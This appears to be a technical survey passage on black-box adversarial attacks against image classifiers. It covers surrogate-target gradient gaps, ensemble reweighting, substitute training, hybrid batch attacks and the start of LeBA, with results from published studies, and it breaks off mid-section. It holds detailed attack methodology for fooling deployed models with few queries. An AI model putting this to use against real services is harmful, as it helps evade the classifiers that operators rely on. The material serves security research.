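# Adaptive surrogate models in black-box attacks: ensemble weights and fine-tuning updated from query feedback

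## Surrogate models and the gap between surrogate and target

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, changing a photograph's pixels too faintly for a person to notice can turn a model's confident "dog" into a confident "cat". Anyone who has the model's parameters can find such a change easily by using calculus to work out the direction in which to adjust each pixel. Most commercial models are available only through an interface that takes inputs and returns answers, so an outside attacker can't calculate these directions directly. The attacker can instead work on a *surrogate*, a model they hold in full, and hope that whatever fools it also fools the *target*, the model under attack. With an *adaptive* surrogate, the attacker also sends inputs to the target and uses the answers to bring the surrogate closer to it.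 Each input sent, together with its answer, is a *query*, and queries cost money and attract attention.

The clean input is $x$, its true class is $y$, the perturbation is $\delta$ and the target model is $f_T$. A valid attack must stay within a *perturbation budget*, $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. Under the maximum norm ($p=\infty$), no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the Euclidean norm ($p=2$), $\varepsilon$ limits the length of the whole perturbation. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a maximum-norm budget of 4/255 lets each one change by up to four levels. An *untargeted* attack succeeds when the target returns any class other than $y$. A *targeted* attack succeeds only when the target returns a chosen class $y^*$, which is one of 999 wrong classes on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

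The attack setting also depends on what the target returns. In the *score-based* setting, it returns a probability or confidence score for each class, and in the *hard-label* setting, it returns only the top class. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) add an intermediate setting in which the target returns scores for only the top few classes, and they found it little studied.

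### Attacking a model one holds

The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train sturdier ones. Let $L$ be an attack loss, a number that falls as the attack nears its goal. PGD starts from no perturbation, or from a random one inside the budget, and repeats

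$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta^t - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta^t), y^*))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ measures how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. The sign function keeps only whether each of these rates is positive or negative. Every pixel value then moves by the step size $\lambda$, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings any change that exceeds the budget back within it. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single full-sized step of this kind. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images from two small datasets. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, and took this as evidence that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better.

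For $L$ many attacks use the *margin loss*, which goes back to an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner; the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes it out under that name. In the targeted form that Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, adopt, it reads

$$L(f(x), y^*) = \max\Big(\max_{j\neq y^*} f(x)_j - f(x)_{y^*},\; -\kappa\Big),$$

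where $f(x)_j$ is the model's raw score for class $j$. If "dog" scores 5 and the chosen class "cat" scores 2, the loss is 3. Once "cat" overtakes every rival the loss turns negative, so its sign alone tells the attacker whether the attack has worked. The constant $\kappa$ sets how large a lead is worth pursuing. A larger lead helps when the example has to fool some other model as well, since examples that a surrogate misclassifies with high confidence tend to carry over better. The untargeted version swaps the roles and takes the score of the true class minus the best score among the others.

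An attacker who doesn't have the target model can compute the margin loss from the scores it returns, but not the gradient of that loss, which PGD needs for every step.

### Transfer attacks, query attacks and the mixture

In a *transfer attack*, the attacker runs PGD using a surrogate's gradients and sends the finished image to the target. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, regard this as the most realistic threat because the attacker contacts the target only to deliver the image, so limiting the query rate doesn't stop the attack. But if the surrogate was a poor choice, the attack has no way to correct for it.

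A pure query attack uses no surrogate. In the simplest score-based version, the attacker slightly raises and lowers one pixel value and compares the target's two outputs to estimate one component of its gradient. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes about 300,000 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. Later methods use far fewer queries by probing along random directions or searching a smaller space of perturbations. In the hard-label setting, the target returns no scores to compare, so the attacker must search along the boundary where the top class changes.

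Surrogates and queries are worth combining because they have different weaknesses. A surrogate provides a full gradient without querying the target, but it is the gradient of the wrong model, while a query returns only a few numbers about the target itself. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) ran 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks in one code base and found that score-based attacks that used surrogates made better use of both queries and perturbation budget.

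Suya and colleagues sort these hybrid attacks by whether surrogates improve the query attack or the target's responses improve the surrogates. Surrogates can improve a query attack by providing a better starting point or a better set of directions to sample. Adaptive surrogates belong to the second group, and how much they can improve depends on how much they differ from the target at the start.

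### Measuring the gap

The literature measures that distance in at least three ways, and they come apart more than one might expect.

*Agreement on clean inputs* is the share of unmodified inputs to which both models assign the same class. It is easy to estimate and explain.

*Gradient cosine* compares the directions in which the two models' losses change. With $g_S$ and $g_T$ for the input gradients of surrogate and target at the same image,

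$$\cos(g_S, g_T) = \frac{g_S^\top g_T}{\|g_S\|_2\,\|g_T\|_2}.$$

A value of 1 means that the gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are orthogonal. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) showed why this is the right quantity to look at, at least for small perturbations. Under a Euclidean budget, the best perturbation for the surrogate is a step of length $\varepsilon$ straight down its gradient. If the target's loss is treated as linear near $x$, this step lowers it by $\varepsilon\,\|g_T\|_2\cos(g_S,g_T)$, while a step down the target's own gradient would lower it by $\varepsilon\,\|g_T\|_2$. The ratio is the cosine, so with a cosine of 0.1 the transfer attack achieves a tenth of the reduction. Under the maximum norm, the ratio is the sum of the target gradient's absolute values over the pixels where the two gradients' signs agree,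 minus the sum where they disagree, divided by the sum over all pixels.

*Transfer rate* is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that also fool the target. This is the figure an attacker cares about, and it depends heavily on which images and attempts are counted. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes are not counted as successful attacks. The denominator includes every attempted attack, even those that failed on the surrogate.

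High agreement between surrogate and target on clean inputs is weak evidence that their gradients are similar. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of inputs must agree on at least 90%, because both are usually right. Agreement compares the models' outputs at natural inputs, whereas gradients describe how those outputs change as the input moves, including in directions along which natural data may never vary. Suppose that two features always have the same value in natural data, +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Model A uses only the first feature, and model B uses only the second. They agree on every natural input, yet their gradients are orthogonal, so an attacker who changes the first feature from +1 to −1 flips A's prediction without affecting B's.

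Real networks can also agree on labels while having nearly orthogonal gradients. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested five ImageNet classifiers on 100 images that all five classified correctly. The models' gradients were almost orthogonal, and a targeted example made on one model produced the chosen class on another only 0 to 4% of the time. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) trained eight pairs of small digit classifiers to have parallel gradients and eight to have orthogonal ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the orthogonal pairs. The attack budget in that test was more than three times the one they otherwise used, so the difference between the rates is more informative than either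 rate alone. They also proposed, as a defence, training a second network to make the same predictions as the first while keeping their gradients orthogonal.

In a more recent study outside image recognition, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) trained small surrogates to imitate the probability outputs of classifiers that detect network intrusions. The surrogates matched their targets on roughly 98 to 99% of clean inputs. The researchers then measured the attack's advantage over random noise of the same size by subtracting the noise's success rate from the attack's. For one target, TabICL, this advantage was 0.351 on one dataset and 0.001 on the other at the same small budget, so near-perfect imitation on clean data did not guarantee a useful surrogate. Similarly, for language models, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) defines separate scores for whether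 two models give similar outputs and for whether removing the same piece of the input affects both alike. It treats a high score on the first and a low score on the second as a critical failure.

The cosine between two models' gradients does not determine the transfer rate either. Liu and colleagues' models had nearly orthogonal gradients, yet *untargeted* examples made on one model fooled another 61 to 95% of the time. This is partly because the perturbations changed pixel values by about 23 levels (root-mean-square), and over that distance the gradient at the clean image poorly predicts how the loss changes. Liu and colleagues also found that the regions different models assign to the correct class have similar outlines. When Wang and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to four levels, PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) fooled three other architectures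 2.8% of the time on average, and targeted examples did not transfer at all.

Transfer rates between two models can depend on which one is the surrogate, whereas the cosine is the same in both directions. In the same experiments, examples from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks in 0.4% of cases, while the reverse direction gave 5.6%. The second figure slightly overstates the target's resistance, because only 32.2% of the attempts had worked on the robust surrogate itself. Demontis and colleagues' formula offers one possible reason for the asymmetry, since it multiplies the cosine by the target's gradient size $\|g_T\|_2$, which is smaller for a smoother model. Wang and colleagues point to another reason, which is that robust models respond to compact regions of the image, while ordinary models respond to scattered pixels that a robust model largely ignores.

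Architecture also affects transfer, though a shared architecture evidently doesn't guarantee it. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) reports that convolutional networks and vision transformers, the two main families of image classifier, have extremely different gradients and that attacks transfer less well between them. Across nine attacks and 181 models, Fenaux and colleagues found that attackers did better when the surrogate and target were both hardened against attack or both unhardened. An attacker who cannot see the target does not know which case applies, so the target's answers to queries become useful.

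### What the answers can change

An attacker with several surrogates $f_1,\dots,f_N$ can combine them into one loss,

$$L_S(x+\delta, y^*) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,L(f_i(x+\delta), y^*),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

and run PGD on the sum. Combination helps even without feedback. Liu and colleagues wrote down a weighted objective of this sort (they averaged the models' probabilities rather than their losses), set all the weights equal, and attacked each of their five classifiers with the other four. Targeted transfer rose from at most 4% to between 11 and 46%, with somewhat larger perturbations. Any attack that goes on to adjust the surrogates has to beat a static ensemble like this one before the adjustment can take credit.

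An attack can use query feedback in three ways. It can adjust the *ensemble weights* $w_i$ to give more weight to surrogates that resemble the target. It can fine-tune the surrogates' *parameters* on the target's outputs. Or it can set a single *coefficient* that scales a surrogate's gradient or loss relative to the information from the queries, without changing the surrogate. This last kind of attack benefits from even a small positive cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the target's.

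All three fit one template. Let $\phi$ stand for whatever the attacker updates. Then the attacker wants

$$\min_{\phi}\; L\big(f_T(x+\delta^*(\phi)),\,y^*\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L_S(x+\delta, y^*;\phi).$$

This is a *bilevel* problem, in which an outer choice, $\phi$, is judged by the solution of an inner problem that depends on it. The attacker solves the inner problem approximately with PGD on their own machine, without querying the target. The outer objective is how well the resulting image performs on the target.

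Ordinary gradient descent would be the natural way to improve $\phi$, and the chain rule shows where it breaks down:

$$\nabla_\phi L_T = \Big(\frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial \phi}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_x L_T.$$

The attacker can at least approximate the factor on the left, which describes how the crafted perturbation changes with $\phi$. The factor on the right is the target's input gradient, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. The attacker therefore crafts images for two slightly different values of $\phi$, sends both to the target, and keeps whichever gives the lower loss. In the hard-label setting, the target often returns the same class for both images, so the attacker can't tell which value is better.

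This kind of trial and error is practical when $\phi$ is small. Twenty ensemble weights can be tested one at a time with two queries each, and the BASES attack by Cai and colleagues relies on this. A network has millions of parameters, so nobody searches over them this way. Fine-tuning replaces the outer objective with an easier one, training the surrogate to reproduce the target's answers to past queries. The attacker can compute the gradient for this training because it runs through the surrogate alone. But the training rewards agreement on the queried inputs, and, as above, the surrogate can agree closely with the target while their gradients differ. Answers to slightly perturbed copies of one image are more informative than answers to unrelated clean images, because two nearby answers constrain the target's slope between those inputs. Cai and colleagues, reviewing earlier attacks, wrote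 that fine-tuning on query feedback brings only very slight improvements.

### Two surrogates in two dimensions, and in three

A two-pixel example shows what reweighting can do and its limits. Near the image in question, two surrogates have loss gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the target's gradient is $(0.96, 0.28)$, all of length 1. The weighted ensemble's gradient is then $(w_1, w_2)$.

With equal weights the cosine with the target is

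$$\frac{0.5\times 0.96 + 0.5\times 0.28}{\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}} = \frac{0.62}{0.707} \approx 0.88.$$

The first surrogate alone would have had a cosine of 0.96, so averaging in the second lowered it. The best weights are proportional to the target's own components, $0.96/1.24 \approx 0.77$ and $0.28/1.24 \approx 0.23$, and they bring the cosine to 1. An attacker with access to scores can find these weights with three queries, one for the clean image and one after a step down each surrogate's gradient. A step of length $\varepsilon$ lowers the target's loss by $0.96\,\varepsilon$ for the first surrogate and $0.28\,\varepsilon$ for the second, which gives the ratio of the weights. If the target's second component had been −0.28, the best nonnegative weights would have used only the first surrogate, with a cosine of 0.96.

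If we add a third pixel that does not affect the surrogates' outputs, their gradients become $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The target's gradient becomes $(0.48, 0.14, 0.87)$, again of length 1 to within rounding.

| Target gradient | Equal weights | Best weights (0.77, 0.23) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| (0.48, 0.14, 0.87) | 0.44 | 0.50 |

No choice of weights gives more than 0.5, because every combination of the two surrogates has a zero where the target has its largest component. As long as the attack moves only along directions that the surrogates supply, any further gain requires changing the surrogates. The attacker gets no warning of this limit, because the two probing steps now lower the loss by $0.48\,\varepsilon$ and $0.14\,\varepsilon$, the same ratio as before, and so lead to the same weights.

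PGD recomputes the gradients at every step and keeps only their signs, so the perturbations an ensemble can produce do not form a linear subspace. Still, twenty surrogates provide at most twenty linearly independent gradients at any one point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, so the target's gradient can lie mostly outside their span.

Retraining on the right data could in principle supply the third component. If every query so far has changed only the first two pixels, the answers contain no information about the effect of the third, and the output of a surrogate that fits them perfectly may still not depend on that pixel.

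## Retraining local models on labels from earlier queries

What a surrogate can learn from a target's answers depends on which inputs the attacker sends. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) chose these inputs using the surrogate's derivatives and called the method substitute training. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, treat it as the original transfer attack. The method requires queries that serve only to train the surrogate. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid these extra queries by training on the labels that a query attack already collects while it works on an image. This improved the surrogates on handwritten digits but made them much worse on small colour photographs.

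### Substitute training

Papernot and colleagues assumed a hard-label target and an attacker with between a hundred and a thousand images and no knowledge of the target's architecture. That is too few images to train a useful surrogate, and padding them out with random noise didn't work. Their solution makes new images out of old ones, in rounds:

1. The attacker sends every new image $x$ to the target and records the class $c(x)$ that comes back.
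2. The attacker trains a surrogate $F$ from scratch on all the labelled images so far.
3. For each image, the attacker computes how the surrogate's output for class $c(x)$ changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel by a fixed step $\lambda$ according to the sign of that derivative.
4. The moved copies join the set, and the next round begins.

If $S_\rho$ is the set of images in round $\rho$, then

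$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \{\,x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x F_{c(x)}(x)) : x \in S_\rho\,\}.$$

The full table of these derivatives, with one row per class, is the surrogate's Jacobian, so the procedure is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. It takes new samples in the directions where the surrogate's output varies most, on the reasoning that those directions need the most data.

In the formula, a positive $\lambda$ raises the surrogate's confidence in the class the target gave, which one would not expect to lead towards a class boundary. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) restates the step with the gradient of the training loss, which reverses it and turns each new image into a fast-gradient-sign example against the current surrogate. When Papernot and colleagues flipped the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds, a neural-network surrogate matched a neural-network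 target on 89% of test digits instead of 78%. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction had pushed pixels beyond their permitted range. The flip also moves images towards the boundary in some rounds, which may be part of the reason for the improvement.

The training set doubles every round, so $n$ starting images require $n\cdot 2^{\rho}$ queries after $\rho$ rounds. A hundred images become 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. The attacker can stop the doubling after $\sigma$ rounds by extending only $\kappa$ randomly drawn images in each later round. This method, called *reservoir sampling*, lowers the total to $n\cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho-\sigma)$ queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) gives the same count. With $\sigma=3$ and $\kappa=400$, ten rounds take 3,600 queries for the same hundred images.

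### What the dedicated queries bought

The first remote target was a classifier that MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, had trained automatically on 50,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Papernot and colleagues had uploaded the images but could see only the labels the trained model returned. Starting from 150 test images, six rounds produced a surrogate with 81.20% accuracy, and the target misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made using that surrogate. Starting from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate reached 67.00% accuracy, yet the target still misclassified 78.72% of the resulting adversarial examples. The formula above gives 9,600 queries for the first run and 6,400 for the second.

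They repeated the test on models that Amazon's and Google's services had trained on the same digits, with both a neural network and a logistic regression (a single-layer linear classifier) as the surrogate. The share of adversarial examples that the targets misclassified was:

| Queries | Amazon, network surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, network surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
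|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with sign flips and reservoir sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

These rates are high, but the test was easy because the attack was untargeted and could change every pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 of 255 levels. Amazon's documentation showed that its model was a logistic regression. Against that model, the logistic regression surrogate gained only a quarter of a percentage point from the last 5,600 queries. The network surrogates gained 9 to 13 points from them.

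More accurate surrogates didn't reliably transfer better. On a dataset of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, a surrogate that began with 500 images reached 60.12% accuracy and two that began with 1,000 reached about 71%, but the less accurate one transferred at least as well as the others. Gradients give better evidence that retraining makes the surrogate more like the target. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the two models' loss gradients, pixel by pixel, across 10,000 images of digits. In the centre of the image, where the strokes are, the gradient signs agreed more often than chance, and the agreement grew between the first round and the sixth.

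They didn't compare this surrogate with one trained on the same number of images with their true labels, so the value of the target's answers remains unclear. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) came closer to this comparison in *Beware the Black-Box*. They gave attackers the real training images from a clothing dataset and from CIFAR-10, which contains 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. One attacker kept the original labels, and another replaced them with the target's answers and could add synthetic images. Nine defences ranked in much the same order under both attacks, as one would expect, since an accurate target mostly returns labels that the attacker already had.

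Juuti and colleagues noted that the original substitute training method trains each surrogate for only ten passes over the data. They chose the learning rate and number of passes by cross-validation, allowed up to 320 passes, and changed how the attacker generates inputs. Transfer rates rose by 29 to 44 percentage points over earlier methods on two datasets. They also found that labels alone were enough to train an accurate surrogate, but that full probabilities improved the transfer of its adversarial examples. This is consistent with the idea that a surrogate can agree with a target's decisions without sharing its gradients.

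In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning*, Li, Yi and Zhang (2018) reduced the number of queries by selecting which images to send. They generated candidates with stronger attacks that pushed images across the current surrogate's decision boundary, then queried only those the surrogate was least certain about. Because uncertain images tend to come from the same small region, Li, Yi and Zhang also ranked candidates by their distance from the nearest image already in the training set. On MNIST, reducing the target's accuracy to 10% took more than 10,000 queries with the original method, more than 1,600 with the uncertainty rule and 600 with both rules. On CIFAR-10, it took more than 25,600, more than 5,000 and 400 queries, respectively.

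The CIFAR-10 figure is hard to reconcile with the same study's runs without selection, where none of six ways of generating images had brought the target's accuracy below 25% after 25,600 queries. Selection adds few images per round, so the surrogate is retrained many more times for the same number of queries, which may explain part of the difference. In the runs without selection, the surrogate that matched the target more closely did not always produce the stronger attack. The surrogate trained on fast-gradient-sign images matched the target on 84% of the dataset and reduced its accuracy to 34%, while one trained on images from the DeepFool attack matched it on 80% and reduced its accuracy to 26%.

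All these surrogates started out untrained. If an attacker can download a competent pretrained model instead, the update has to improve on that model.

### The hybrid batch attack

Suya and colleagues gave their attacker local models, a target model that returns scores, and a batch of images to attack, called seeds. They began with three hypotheses. The first was that an adversarial example made on the local models is a better starting point for a query attack than the original image, even if it fails to transfer. The second was that the labels collected during query attacks can improve the local models. The third was that local gradients can guide the query attack directly, but they dropped it after finding that the local and target gradients were almost orthogonal.

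For each seed, the attacker runs 100 steps of PGD on the summed loss of the local ensemble and sends the resulting image to the target. If that image fools the target, the attack ends after one query. Otherwise, a query attack starts from that image and continues until it succeeds or reaches its query limit, which was 4,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit still applies to the distance from the original seed. Whether or not the attack succeeds, the attacker then adds its queries to the local models' training set.

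They tested two query attacks that estimate the target's gradient from scores. AutoZOOM compares the target's output before and after a small random change, using two queries per step. NES (natural evolution strategies) averages over many random changes before each step.

Both attacks therefore produce probes, which are the current image plus a little random noise, and images that result from a step along the estimated gradient. Suya and colleagues kept only the latter, because those images move towards the target's decision boundary and so give more information about where it lies. A probe usually has the same top class as the image it came from, so it adds very little as a labelled training example, though methods that match gradients can use its scores.

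The training set began with the 1,000 seeds and their true labels. They capped it at the size of the standard training set, 60,000 images for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10, and drew a random sample of that size once the total exceeded the cap. They fine-tuned the models after every 50 seeds on MNIST (about 20 updates) and every 100 on CIFAR-10 (about 10). They didn't fine-tune on ImageNet because both the attacks and the retraining took too much computation.

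Starting from a local example saved many queries, even before any tuning. With AutoZOOM on an ordinary MNIST model, the average number of queries per success fell from 1,610 to 282. This was partly because 62.8% of the candidates transferred immediately, but the average also fell from 3,248 to 770 among the seeds that needed a query attack. On CIFAR-10, the overall average fell from 1,203 to 276. On ImageNet, only 3.4% of candidates transferred, but the average with NES still fell from 18,797 to 14,430. These attacks targeted the least likely class for each image or class, which is harder than the untargeted attacks above.

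### Tuning on MNIST and CIFAR-10

To measure what tuning added, Suya and colleagues ran the same attack with static and with tuned local models. They measured transfer on 1,000 images not used in the attack and averaged all results over five runs. The attacks were targeted for normal target models and untargeted for "robust" ones, which Mądry and colleagues had hardened by *adversarial training* (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels). Each cell below gives the static figure, then the tuned one.

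| Target | Query attack | Transfer rate (%) | Queries per success | Seeds attacked successfully (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | AutoZOOM | 60.6 → 74.7 | 282 → 194 | 98.9 → 99.5 |
| MNIST, normal | NES | 60.6 → 76.9 | 1,000 → 671 | 89.2 → 92.2 |
| MNIST, robust | AutoZOOM | 3.4 → 5.1 | 49,776 → 42,755 | 7.5 → 8.6 |
| MNIST, robust | NES | 3.4 → 4.8 | 69,275 → 51,429 | 5.5 → 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | AutoZOOM | 65.6 → 19.7 | 276 → 459 | 98.2 → 96.3 |
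| CIFAR-10, normal | NES | 65.6 → 40.7 | 340 → 427 | 99.8 → 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | AutoZOOM | 9.4 → 10.1 | 2,532 → 2,564 | 65.3 → 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | NES | 9.4 → 10.7 | 7,317 → 7,303 | 38.0 → 37.6 |

Tuning the local models on labels from earlier queries helped in every row of the MNIST results and required no extra queries. On the normal target, however, most of the improvement over a plain query attack came from using static local models. With AutoZOOM, the full method needed 1,416 fewer queries per success than the plain attack, and static models alone accounted for 1,328 of that reduction (94%). On the robust target, most of the improvement came from tuning. AutoZOOM needed 50,102 queries per success without local models, 49,776 with static ones and 42,755 with tuned ones.

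On the normal CIFAR-10 target with AutoZOOM, tuning the local models cut the transfer rate by more than two thirds and raised the number of queries by two thirds. The attack still succeeded on 96.3% of the seeds because the query attack made up for the poor candidates, so an attacker who tracked only the success rate could miss the decline.

Suya and colleagues also tried tuning the local models on labels from ordinary query attacks that started from the original images. On the normal MNIST target, transfer rose to 64.4% with AutoZOOM and 77.9% with NES. On the normal CIFAR-10 target, it fell to 8.6% with AutoZOOM and 33.4% with NES, lower than in the hybrid runs. So starting from local adversarial examples didn't cause the drop on CIFAR-10, and may have made it smaller.

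### Why the CIFAR-10 models got worse

Suya and colleagues say they do not clearly understand the failure, but they guess that the by-products may be too uniform to train on, because a query attack produces a long series of images that all closely resemble one seed. By-products are also unusual images by construction, and Suya and colleagues connect the failure with a finding by Nicholas Carlini and co-workers that MNIST models learn well from unusual images, whereas CIFAR-10 models learn better from typical ones.

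The static hybrid attack with AutoZOOM made about 270,000 queries over 1,000 CIFAR-10 seeds. At two queries per step, that leaves roughly 135,000 stepped images beside 1,000 natural ones, so a random sample of 50,000 would contain fewer than 400 natural images. NES uses more queries per step and so leaves fewer stepped images for the same number of queries, and it did less harm. The ordinary query attacks made about four times as many AutoZOOM queries as the hybrid ones, and did more harm. These results fit the idea that stepped images crowd out natural ones. But the count is about the same for MNIST, where tuning helped, so crowding can't be the full explanation, though it may matter less for digits.

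Li and colleagues' result gives the diversity explanation some support, since adding a distance rule to their selection reduced the queries needed on both datasets. But their surrogates began with almost no training, so the result doesn't show that varied queries would have helped a pretrained ensemble with 65.6% transfer.

The labels are another possible cause. A targeted query attack stops as soon as the target returns the chosen class, so at most one image per seed can carry that label. In the hybrid attack, the other images lie near one that fools the local models, but the target has given them some other class, often the original one. Fine-tuning on these images resembles adversarial training, because it teaches the local models to resist the perturbations they were supposed to supply. Suya and colleagues saw this on MNIST, where PGD's success rate against the tuned local models themselves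 dropped from 96.6% to 25.2% in one run.

Hardened surrogates transfer badly to a normal CIFAR-10 target. A purpose-built robust ensemble had a transfer rate of 18.4%, close to the 19.7% of the AutoZOOM-tuned one. But if accidental hardening were the main cause, tuned models should do much better against a robust target, and in the runs against that target their transfer rate rose by only about one point. The three CIFAR-10 surrogates were small networks of an old design (LeNet). They may have had too little capacity to become robust, so that tuning only made them worse at the task. Suya and colleagues don't report the surrogates' accuracy on clean images after tuning, which would help to decide between these explanations.

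They propose two remedies but test neither. One is to mix natural seeds with the by-products. The original 1,000 seeds were already in the pool, so this would change nothing unless the attacker fixed their share of each sample or found many more natural images. The other is to freeze part of the ensemble so that some members keep their original gradients. The best single CIFAR-10 model reached 53% targeted transfer, which suggests that even one frozen member could preserve much of the transferability. It wouldn't guarantee that rate, since PGD follows the summed loss and the damaged models would still affect the perturbation.

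The attacker could also guard against bad updates without extra queries. The attack already sends every local candidate to the target before starting a query attack, so the 100 seeds after each CIFAR-10 update give a fresh estimate of the transfer rate. A fall from 65% to 20% would be obvious within one interval, and the attacker could go back to the earlier models. The published algorithm has no such check and keeps every update.

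### Normal and robust local models

The static ensemble of normal models was of little use against robust targets. Suya and colleagues suspected that normal and robust models are vulnerable in different places, and tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing the three normal surrogates with two adversarially trained ones. The transfer rate to the robust target rose from 10.1% to 40.7%.

| | Three normal surrogates | Two robust surrogates |
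|---|---|---|
| Transfer to normal target (targeted) | 63.6% | 18.4% |
| Transfer to robust target (untargeted) | 10.1% | 40.7% |
| Query saving on normal target, AutoZOOM | 77.1% | 35.7% |
| Query saving on robust target, AutoZOOM | 3.8% | 20.5% |
| Query saving on robust target, NES | 0.7% | 32.1% |

The savings are relative to a query attack that starts from the original image. Candidates that failed to transfer also became more useful as starting points. With AutoZOOM on the robust target, the local example beat the original image for 95.5% of seeds, up from 73.1%. Tuning the normal ensemble had raised its transfer to the same target by at most 1.3 points, so the initial choice of surrogate type mattered far more than retraining a poorly chosen one.

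Pooling normal and robust surrogates doesn't help an attacker who can't tell which kind of target they face. Suya and colleagues tried all 31 combinations of the five models and found none that transferred well to both targets. The full set reached 63.5% on the normal target and 9.5% on the robust one, almost the same as the three normal models alone. Their explanation is that PGD can lower the summed loss most easily by fooling the normal models, so it does little to fool the robust ones. They suggest making the attack focus on the robust models, or trying several ensembles on the first few seeds and keeping the one that transfers best. The second option uses the target's answers to select models but doesn't update their parameters.

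### Using the answers to choose images

In the batch setting, an attacker who needs only some successes can also use the target's answers, without retraining, to find the easiest seeds and attack them first. Suya and colleagues first ranked seeds by how many local models PGD had fooled and how few steps it had needed, and sent the target one candidate for each seed. They then ranked the seeds whose candidates failed by the attack loss, computed from the scores the target had just returned, and ran the query attack in that order.

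With normal surrogates and the robust CIFAR-10 target, prioritizing the seeds cut the average number of queries for the first ten successes out of 1,000 seeds from 24,054 in random order to 20.4. Nearly all of that reduction came from finding direct transfers early. The target's scores became useful once the direct transfers had run out. Finding ten more successes with AutoZOOM took 1,248 queries when seeds were ordered by the target's scores, 3,465 when they were ordered by the local models and 26,336 in random order. These figures apply to an attacker who can choose which seeds to attack, and the reduction shrinks as the attacker needs to succeed on a larger share of the batch.

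Later work by some of the same researchers kept the local starting points but did not tune the local models. In *SoK*, the 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues compared a simple combination of their own with ODS-RGF, a published attack that uses surrogate gradients to choose its search directions. The combination first sends candidates from four static surrogates, then runs the Square Attack, a random-search method, on those that fail to transfer. It succeeded on every image with an average of 117 queries, compared with 1,242 for ODS-RGF and 2,317 for the Square Attack alone. The survey also concludes that older ways of training a surrogate on a target's labels fail on complex image classification tasks. Any retraining method that starts from pretrained models therefore has to outperform an attack that leaves those models unchanged and sends their examples first.

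## Training a surrogate to match the target's gradients

The small random probes that Suya and colleagues discarded become useful once the surrogate trains on the target's scores instead of its labels. Suppose a slight change to the image lowers the target's confidence in "dog" from 0.80 to 0.76. The attacker has then measured how steeply the target's output falls in that direction, and can train the surrogate to have the same slope there. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) built the Learnable Black-Box Attack (LeBA) on this idea in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*. They also ran the same attack with a static surrogate, under the name SimBA++, so comparing the two shows the effect of the training.

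The attack is untargeted and uses the target model's scores. Its Euclidean budget is 16.37 for a 299 by 299 colour image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over the image, this budget allows each value to change by about 8 of 255 levels.

### The attack, with and without learning

Both versions extend SimBA, an earlier query attack that never estimates a gradient. SimBA picks a random direction from a fixed set, takes a small step along it and queries the target. If the attack loss falls, it keeps the step; otherwise it tries the opposite step.

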